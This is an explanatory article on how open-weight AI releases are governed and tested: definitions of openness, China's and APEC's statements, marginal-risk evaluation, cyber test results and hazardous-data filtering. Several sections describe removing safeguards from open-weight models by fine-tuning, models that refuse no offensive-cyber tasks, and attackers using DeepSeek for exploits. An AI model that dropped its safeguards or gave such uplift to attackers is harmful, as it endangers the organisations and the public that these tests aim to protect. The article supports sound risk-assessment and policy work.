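# Security rules, compatibility and limits on sharing in open-source AI

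## What open-source AI shares and what governments ask of it

Open-source AI is the practice of sharing the parts of an artificial intelligence system (its trained parameters, code, data and documentation) under licences that let other people use, change and redistribute them. The name and many of the practices come from open-source software, where programmers publish a program's source code so that anyone can read and improve it. Companies, universities and volunteers now exchange AI models in a similar way, mostly through hosting platforms, which are websites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope that store and distribute the files.

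Sharing a capable model is riskier than sharing a text editor because anyone who has the files can try to remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the files. Communities and governments have therefore started to write rules on how developers should test models for misuse, what they should withhold, how to protect files from tampering and who must act when something goes wrong. Writing these rules is difficult partly because people use the word "open" for very different releases.

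### What a release can contain

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. To run the model, a user also needs the architecture (the layout of the network) and the inference code, which passes inputs through it. To retrain the model or find out why it behaves as it does, the user also needs the training code and data. Developers may add evaluation results, a model card describing intended uses and risks, a data card describing the training data, and documentation for the application programming interface (API), through which other programs send requests to the model. A company can also offer access only through an API and keep everything else on its own servers, which makes the model closed.

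An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer withholds other parts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most frontier models loosely called open source are only open-weight. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly produced the framework.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Those freedoms are hard to exercise without the underlying materials, so the developer must publish the parameters (weights), the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough that "a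 skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". A developer who publishes the weights without the code and data information has not met the definition.

Data information is distinct from the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. The developer must share any data that others may legally copy and reshare. For data that is public, or that a third party supplies (perhaps for a fee), the developer must say where to get it. For data that nobody may share, such as patient records, the developer only has to provide a detailed description.

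That last allowance is the contested one. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. OSI replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the original data, and that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Each side seems right about a different task, since a firm can adapt a model to legal work without the original data, but an auditor who suspects that someone planted poisoned examples in the training set needs it.

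Even with the allowance, few well-known models pass. When OSI's volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components or had incompatible terms. OSI calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a Linux Foundation scheme, is more useful for recording exactly what a release lacks. It divides a full release into 17 components, two of them optional, and sorts releases into three classes.

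| Class | What the developer publishes | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final parameters, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Run, study, modify and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus code for training, inference and evaluation, the evaluation data, and supporting libraries | Debug the model and test the developer's claims |
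| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, data preprocessing code and intermediate checkpoints | Inspect and reproduce the whole course of training |

In the Linux Foundation's scheme, a release reaches a class only if it includes every required component under a suitable open licence, except that training datasets may carry any licence or none. Terms that forbid certain uses disqualify it. The scheme therefore grades completeness but treats openness as yes or no, although Tse and colleagues describe both it and the OSI definition as treating openness as a spectrum. A model that forbids a single use fails even if it comes with every dataset, while a Class III model with far fewer components passes. The two schemes are otherwise closely related. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), OSI's proposed definition took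 11 of the Linux Foundation scheme's components and attached licensing requirements to them.

OSI leaves safety and risk limits to "a separate conversation", so a developer can meet its definition without testing for misuse. A security rule that applies to "open-source models" in OSI's sense would also miss most of the powerful models that people download.

### One model, followed downstream

Suppose a company, the developer, trains a language model called Tamarack. Until release, the developer can test the model, retrain it, remove hazardous material from the training data, or decide not to publish. A government with authority over the company can require any of these steps if its laws allow.

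The developer then uploads the weights to a hosting platform, which can scan the files for malicious code, ask users to identify themselves before they download, attach a warning or take the page down. The developer can still post new versions, but neither the developer nor the platform can change or delete the copies people have already downloaded.

One of those copies goes to an adapter, a small firm in another country. The firm fine-tunes Tamarack, training it further on the firm's own examples, to answer questions about tenancy law. It then compresses the model to run on a cheap server and uploads this derivative model to a second platform. The adapter is downstream of the developer and upstream of everyone who uses its version. The adapter decides whether anyone re-tests the safeguards at this point. There is good reason to do so, since fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can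 unintentionally weaken safeguards, as Tse and colleagues note. The developer may never learn that the derivative exists.

A housing charity, the deployer, builds a chatbot on the derivative and runs it on its own server. The charity can filter answers, keep logs, cut off an abusive user or shut the service down, and it is the only party in the chain that can see what tenants type. It may not know that its chatbot descends from Tamarack.

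Six months later, a researcher finds a phrase that bypasses Tamarack's safeguards. The developer publishes a corrected version, and the first platform flags the old one. The correction reaches tenants only after the adapter repeats its fine-tuning on the new weights and the charity installs the result. If the adapter has lost interest, the charity can add a filter or look for another model. A government can put legal pressure on the charity, and perhaps on one of the platforms, but hardly on a stranger abroad who runs the old weights on a private machine. A foundation may also be involved. This is a non-profit body, such as the Linux Foundation, that looks after shared projects under neutral governance. It can repair software it maintains and publish a notice, but it cannot make anyone install the repair.

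Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) describes a real example, a chatbot for learners on AI Class ASEAN, a platform that the ASEAN Foundation runs from Jakarta with support from Google.org. The chatbot uses SEA-LION, a family of open-source models for Southeast Asian languages, so the technology may cross several borders before a learner in Bangkok gets an answer.

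### Why rules are hard to apply

Two things about Tamarack hold for any open-weight model. The first is that publication is irreversible. A company can open a closed model later, but removing an open model's file from a platform only stops new downloads from that page and doesn't affect existing copies. Tse and colleagues examined an earlier risk framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab and found that many of its protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. The developer can't do any of these reliably once the weights are out. Developers therefore have to do most of the safety work before publication, when they know least about what people will do with the model.

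Developers also cannot see or control how people use a model after releasing it openly. A company that serves a model through an API can watch for patterns of abuse and push a fix to every user at once. With an open model, the developer cannot trace a harmful use to its source, and its fixes work only where downstream users adopt them.

Outsiders see little more. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief on Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), explains that no central source of data shows where open models spread, because anyone with enough hardware can run them. Researchers therefore rely on proxies. On Hugging Face, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new derivative models on the site were based on Chinese ones. These figures give a fair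 picture of which models developers are adopting, but they don't measure harm, since a single download may go unused or serve a million people.

Tse and colleagues concede that companies offering closed models through an API also have only a narrow view of what their customers do with the answers. They also observe that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Smaller models need fewer resources, so a wider range of actors could misuse them.

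### What openness is good for

Governments have reason not to discourage open release, because it brings considerable benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own premises so that patient data never leaves the building, and a clinic without reliable internet can run one offline. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can fine-tune a model for it. Security teams can inspect and adapt a model on their own machines when they hunt for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack.

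Open release also helps researchers, because some work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs direct access to the weights. It lets outside auditors check a developer's claims. It also spreads economic power, because a start-up can build on an existing model without paying to train one. Meinhardt and colleagues found that users chose DeepSeek's R1 and V3 because the models were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, not because they were the best at everything.

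How much of this a release delivers depends on how much the developer shares. The weights are enough for the hospital, but a scientist who wants to reproduce the training needs more.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

China has put the case for governing this exchange internationally. On 26 July 2025 the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance published a 13-point plan, whose official English text is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It is a call to "all parties" and binds nobody. Section 5 supports cross-border open-source communities and contains four requests that bear on the rules for sharing:

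- an "open-source compliance system";
- "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities", which the parties should both clarify and implement;
- better "compatibility, adaptation, and inter-connectivity between upstream and downstream products";
- the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources".

The plan defines none of these terms. Among software developers, "open-source compliance" usually means keeping to licence terms, but a government could as easily mean compliance with its security law. "Compatibility" might concern file formats, chips or licences. "Non-sensitive" matters most, because anything sensitive falls outside the promise of openness, and the plan provides no list, test or authority for deciding what is sensitive. A virologist, a trade official and a privacy regulator would each decide differently.

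Translation adds a further uncertainty, because the Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both "safety" and "security". The Chinese text, which China (2025) submitted to a United Nations commission on science and technology, uses the word in two places in section 5. The official English version has "secure" where the text describes open-source platforms and "safety" where it describes the guidelines for communities. The newsletter Sinocism translates the second phrase as "technical security guidelines". An English-speaking community would read "safety guidelines" as a call to test whether a model helps people do harm, and "security guidelines" as a call to sign files, scan uploads and protect accounts. The Chinese wording allows both readings, so a community that wants to follow it should probably do both.

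Sinocism also has "free flow" of technical resources where the official text has "open flow". The official version is closer to the Chinese phrase in section 5, 开放流动, which literally means "open flow". The usual word for "free" appears in section 6, on data, where the flow must also be lawful and orderly.

Section 10 gives some hints about content, calling for risk testing, secure development standards and ways to trace AI services. But these measures are for AI in general, and a service is far easier to trace than a downloaded file. Others have begun to supply the missing detail. Tse and colleagues describe their framework as "technical safety guidelines for the open source community", which is nearly the plan's wording, but it is voluntary and comes from one company and one non-governmental organisation. China's domestic standards are separate from the plan.

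### The APEC Chengdu Statement

A year later, a wider group backed a similar idea. Digital ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026 and adopted a joint statement. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that 21 economies, including the United States and China, backed the statement. It also reports that Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called it the first APEC AI statement to secure ministerial cooperation on open source.

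In paragraph 15 of APEC (2026), the ministers encourage governments to support open-source models and projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment", with due respect for security, data protection and intellectual property. They also encourage cooperation with open-source communities. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), issued the next day, contains the same sentence about assurance.

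The APEC ministers' statement differs in approach from China's 2025 plan, which lists things to build and envisages resources flowing openly unless they are sensitive. The ministers propose no common system or guidelines for open source. They ask governments to favour projects that can give assurance, which ordinarily means evidence that protections work. Elsewhere in the statement, they speak of sharing technology voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms", which leaves each government free to share little. They also acknowledge that their economies take "different approaches" to AI policy, which may explain how Washington and Beijing could both accept the text.

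Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told The News International that the phrase gives a way forward to governments that hesitate over open models but want to test, verify and deploy them. That is politically plausible, but the phrase does not yet work as a rule because the ministers name no test, standard of proof or body to judge the evidence. The words "and deployment" create a harder problem. Tamarack's developer could document its tests and sign its files before release, but only the housing charity could vouch for the chatbot, and the charity may not know which model it is running.

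## Testing how much an open release adds to misuse

The assurance that the APEC ministers asked for would have to cover misuse. To judge that risk, many researchers and developers compare what people can do with a new model with what they could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as the extent to which open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model that drafts convincing scam emails adds very little if a dozen free tools do the same, but one that gets a beginner past a step where beginners normally fail might add a great deal.

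Under their scheme, an assessor describes the threat, the risk and defences that already exist without open models, the evidence of any added (marginal) risk from the release, how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues applied the scheme to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. The studies also covered different parts of the scheme and made different assumptions, which helps to explain why experts kept disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) made much the same criticism of the research, and Tse and colleagues were still making it in November 2026.

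To test properly how much an open release adds to misuse, a developer identifies the likely misusers and their resources, then tests the model both as released and after modifying it as an adversary would. The developer then compares the results with those of existing tools and decides what the difference means.

### Naming the misusers

How useful a model is to an attacker depends partly on how many attempts the attacker can make. Suppose Tamarack breaks into a test system once in a hundred attempts. Someone attacking a live company network would probably set off an alarm long before the hundredth attempt, while a team searching downloaded source code for flaws can keep trying for hours. A tester who allows only five attempts per task will underestimate what that team could do.

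Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing each potential misuser by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found little consistency. The start-up Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, which is specific enough to design a test around. Other companies write of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI don't describe any actors. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published nothing of the kind, although they cannot cut off a misuser after release.

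For Tamarack, the developer might start by comparing a novice with a well-funded group. A novice who lacks the skill to modify the model may be able to download a copy that someone else has modified. The group can modify the model itself and will get more out of it, but may already employ specialists with more expertise than Tamarack can provide. The release could therefore help the novice more.

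### Measuring the model as released and at its worst

Testers have three main methods. Automated tests give the model questions and practical tasks. They are easy to repeat, but they don't capture how a person would work with the model over several weeks. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts the same task without it.

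The uplift trial comes closest to measuring marginal risk, since its control group provides the baseline. Zhang describes one from March 2026, run by the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices who had only internet search. That is a large effect, though people who can answer questions correctly may still be unable to carry out a working experiment.

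A released model may score low because it lacks the ability or because it refuses, and an adversary can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Worst-case testing therefore measures what the model could do after a capable adversary modified it. A trusted team trains the model to stop refusing and to do better in a dangerous field, gives it suitable tools, and repeats the tests in private.

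Removing a model's safeguards can change its test results a lot. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. The gap in dangerous capabilities widened as the models grew. Tests of the released version therefore become a poorer guide to the risk of misuse as models improve, unless developers find safeguards that last (see the next section).

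Some critics argue that governments gain nothing by testing an open model, because people who misuse it will run a version with the safety features removed. A writer for Tech Policy Press replies that people can remove safeguards from closed systems too. That is true, but testing only the released version is still not enough. The critics' argument supports testing the modified version as well, rather than testing neither.

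### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a detailed example of such testing in August 2025, when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, data from the relevant field and at least $1 million for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

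They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an adversary might get from the public version by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Where possible, they also compared the models with human experts.

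The extra training made a clear difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The modified model fell short of the 54% expert baseline on finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored below o3 on the other three biology tests. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

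In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little. The modified model scored below o3 on puzzles from hacking competitions. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless the testers gave hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level puzzles. A well-resourced team might manage that many attempts offline, but needing so many would deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

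Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was available. OpenAI reports that, before it released the weights, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the modified model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This result could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss but not the open rivals, so they underestimated what an adversary could do with the rivals and probably overstated what gpt-oss added, which is the safer error. But their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a determined adversary might have got further than they did.

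OpenAI also brought in outside reviewers. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. One remained unfinished because OpenAI did not share the "internal pre-registered thresholds" it said it had for High capability in biology. Without those thresholds, outsiders can't check OpenAI's conclusion, even though they can check the scores. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve its account before publication.

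METR also pointed out that the assumed adversary did not include, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A novice could then download a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested.

### What testers have found since

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks particular to open weights. They propose four standards for "proportional evaluation". Of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four standards and most met none. Much of the evidence on recent models therefore comes from governments and independent testers, who have focused on hacking.

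In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a longer simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

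The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also tested GLM-5.2 and found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 (CAISI, 2026), which supports the shorter end of AISI's range. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. AISI also warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April.

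The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

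They also tested the models on a simulated corporate network. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, which also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that anyone who runs the model on their own machine can get around its safeguards.

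Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

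In December 2026 AISI found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 on a new set of simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can watch for dangerous requests and block them, while anyone can download K3.1 Pro.

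AISI did not modify K3.1 Pro, so a worst-case test might find more capability. On the other hand, the simulated networks in the July tests had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in route to the target. A model that succeeds on these networks can probably attack a small, badly defended company once it has a foothold, but the tests don't show whether it could defeat a bank's security team.

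### Evidence of actual misuse

Attackers use open-weight models. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models to run cyberattacks on Asian organisations. A Bloomberg story published a month later, *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), describes state-affiliated groups that gave mundane tasks to AI, used it to develop advanced malware, and had more than doubled their attacks since they started using it.

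These cases are better evidence of harm than any simulation, but weak evidence about whether open release contributed to it. DeepSeek publishes its weights and also runs its models as an online service. If the attackers used the service, they did not need the weights, and DeepSeek could have closed their accounts. If they downloaded the weights, nobody could have stopped them. An investigator has to establish which happened before counting an attack as a harm of open release. The doubling is also hard to attribute to AI, because groups that adopt it may be expanding for other reasons as well.

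The cases suggest that testers should look at more than spectacular attacks. An AI that can't complete an attack alone could still take over routine work and let a group attack twice as many targets. A test that scores only complete attacks would not measure this.

Demonstrations are a separate kind of evidence. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open-weight model without guardrails how to make a dangerous virus, and the model answered. This shows that the model would answer such a request, but it would take an expert to judge whether the answer was correct and a comparison to establish whether it gave a novice anything new.

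A shortage of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that open models are rarely misused. Companies that serve closed models can find misuse in their own records, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a private machine. The misuse that depends most on open weights is therefore also the hardest to document.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

The choice of baseline can determine a test's result before anyone runs it. Suppose Tamarack scores 41 out of 100 on a set of hacking tasks as released and 63 after worst-case training. The scores below are invented, but a developer could defend each baseline.

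| Baseline | Baseline score | Tamarack's difference at 63 |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a search engine and textbooks | 35 | +28 |
| Best open rival, as released | 52 | +11 |
| Best open rival, after the same worst-case training | 60 | +3 |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards running | 48 | +15 |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards off | 75 | −12 |

A developer who wants to publish Tamarack can correctly say that it adds only 3 points to what anyone can already download and remains 12 points below the best closed model, while an opponent can correctly say that it adds 28 points to what people could do without AI. The comparison with the open rival after equal training is the most informative for the narrow question of what this release changes, since a misuser who cannot get Tamarack will presumably use the rival.

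However, that comparison has a serious weakness when releases follow one another. Suppose Tamarack is the first of five models from different companies, each 3 points better than the last. The best open score rises from 60 to 63, 66, 69, 72 and 75. Each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have added 15 points and brought open models up to where the closed model stood at the start. If serious harm becomes practical at 70 points, the fourth release crosses that threshold even though it adds no more than the others.

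Comparing with closed models does not solve this. If the best closed model also gains 3 points each time, every open release remains 12 points behind it and passes. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases gradually reaches a high level of risk without any clear jump. The simplest protection is to keep one baseline fixed for a year or more and set a ceiling that applies regardless of what rivals have published.

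The actual gain from one release to the next can be larger than 3 points. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, scored 8 percentage points higher on ExploitBench and got six steps further into the simulated network.

### Whether closed models are a fair baseline

Many people object to using closed models as a baseline at all, because a company can revoke access to a closed model but not to downloaded weights. An open model and a closed model with the same abilities therefore don't necessarily pose the same risk.

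A test by the non-profit SaferAI partly supports the objection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks, but refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

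The same issue applies to the Kimi K3 results. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, which is the right way to find out how far Kimi K3 trails in skill. But the public cannot normally use the leading models without those safeguards, so a result "significantly below" theirs does not show that Kimi K3's release added nothing for an attacker.

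Defenders of the closed baseline can answer that closed safeguards fail too, and that an attacker who gets past them can use the full model. How much this matters depends on the misuser. Someone who needs one dangerous answer may get it before the company notices and bans them. Someone who needs weeks of help with an attack has to avoid detection the whole time, so a downloaded model is worth much more to them. A developer should therefore report the closed model's score both with and without safeguards, and say which is closer to what each kind of misuser could obtain.

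Closed models also give warning of what open models may later be able to do. If open models follow several months behind, defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws. AISI treats the lag mainly as time to prepare, and it is more useful for that than as a justification for releasing a model openly.

### Deciding what the difference means

Some developers have begun to turn these comparisons into rules. Tse and colleagues base the depth of testing on how a model compares with the most capable closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them should go through standard tests, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance. This spares small developers from expensive tests of weak models, but it relies entirely on the disputed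 baseline. Z.AI, which helped write the proposal, mostly releases models that trail the best closed ones.

ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot does not want its open models to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further. To try to follow this rule, the company removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro. But a model can match the best closed system without extending the frontier. If K3.1 Pro satisfies the rule, the rule allows a company to give everyone hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer without controls.

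A workable rule would have to link the scores to harm. Three extra points on a quiz may matter a great deal if they represent the one step at which attacks usually fail, but may mean nothing if the misuser's main obstacle is getting materials. Defences matter too, since a new way to write scam emails is less worrying if existing filters catch them. Zhang suggests that developers commit to a description of the adversary before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. They could also commit to the baseline, the permitted difference and the ceiling, so that a company that has already spent heavily on training doesn't choose its baseline after seeing the scores.

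Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A high score after modification shows that the ability exists, but even in a careful test, a low score may mean that the model is weak or only that the testers had less time, money or skill than someone who later downloads it.

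## Deciding what to withhold from a release

A developer whose tests show too much added risk can hold back particular data, code or findings and publish the rest, or train the model so that it never learns the most dangerous material. Governments also have to decide what to withhold, on a larger scale. China's 2025 plan calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive" resources but doesn't define which resources are sensitive.

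### What makes a resource sensitive

A usable definition of what to withhold needs two conditions. Publishing the resource must make some serious harm easier to cause than it already is, and that harm must outweigh what honest users would lose without the resource. The second condition matters because almost everything on a list of dangerous material is also useful to someone.

| Resource | Who may suffer from publication | Who loses from secrecy |
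|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biological data | The public, possibly in many countries | Vaccine researchers and teams that track outbreaks |
| Cyberattack data, such as working exploits | Organisations that run unpatched software | Security teams that test their own systems |
| Personal data | The people it describes | Researchers and auditors who need real records |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Account owners and their customers | Hardly anyone |
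| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Users of the flawed software | The same users, who don't know they need protection |
| Dangerous research methods | Anyone exposed to what the method makes possible | Scientists who want to check the work or build defences |
| Model weights | Targets of any misuse the model makes easier | Everyone who adapts, studies or privately runs the model |

Credentials are the easy case, because almost nobody has an honest use for someone else's password and the owner can cancel it after a leak. A project should strip them from everything it publishes. Personal data is harder, partly because nobody can cancel a leaked medical diagnosis. Marginal risk is a poor test for such data, since publishing a patient's record harms the patient even if it teaches an attacker nothing new. Deleting the record from the published dataset is not enough if it stays in the training set,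 because language models sometimes repeat passages they have memorised.

People who run software with an undisclosed vulnerability are in danger if someone publishes the details before a fix exists, but also if nobody ever tells them about the flaw. Secrecy should therefore have an end date, normally when most users can install a fix. Setting an end date is much harder for a dangerous method in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

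The decision also depends on how much of the material is already public. Withholding another copy of a freely available paper achieves very little. But a well-organised collection can be more hazardous than the same material scattered across many sources, because it saves readers the work of finding and sorting it.

Withholding the weights, whether by the developer's choice or under a government's export controls, is the broadest measure and burdens honest users the most. It makes sense to ask first whether a narrower measure would be enough, such as keeping hazardous data from the public, keeping it out of training, or removing what a trained model has learned from it.

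### Keeping hazardous data from the public

Under tiered access, whoever holds the data sorts it by hazard and sets stricter requirements for more hazardous tiers. Anyone might download the lowest tier, while the middle tier might require registration and the highest an approved project and a secure computer from which users cannot copy files. The "forget" set of the WMDP-Bio benchmark, a collection of 24,453 biology documents that researchers use to remove knowledge of dangerous topics from models, already requires registration, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

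Deciding where one tier ends and the next begins is the difficult part. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) defined six nested sets of proteins. The widest contains all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms. The next contains only the viral proteins, and the remaining sets narrow to proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants), viruses that infect humans, pathogens of concern, and finally influenza A.

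They built these sets for an experiment on training, but a database could use the same boundaries to control access. Restricting only influenza A would inconvenience a fairly small group of researchers but leave a great deal of related data open. Restricting all viruses would cover most of that data, but it would also burden people who study viruses that infect only bacteria, some of whom hope to use these viruses as medicines.

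Some developers of biological models have already withheld viral data from training. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. Both models have open weights, and much of the missing data remains in public databases, so users can train the models on it themselves. Maiwald and colleagues cite an earlier team that fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful uses.

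Tiered access is therefore most promising for data that laboratories have not yet published. For older data, it can remove a convenient official copy but not the copies people already hold.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also leave hazardous data out of training, whether or not it is public. In data filtering, software searches the training set for unwanted material and removes it before the model learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published one of the most detailed tests of the method. They worked as follows:

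1. They gave the 24,453 WMDP-Bio documents to an existing language model, which extracted key terms such as "pathogen" for a blocklist.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed without further review, because they contained too few blocked terms.
3. A small language model, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and general text, scored the rest.
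4. The program dropped each document that scored above a chosen threshold and kept the others.

The scoring step took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power the team used for training. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the unfiltered data. The strongest filter skipped the scoring step and removed every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller set used in the final phase. A weaker filter used the scoring step in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of the documents there.

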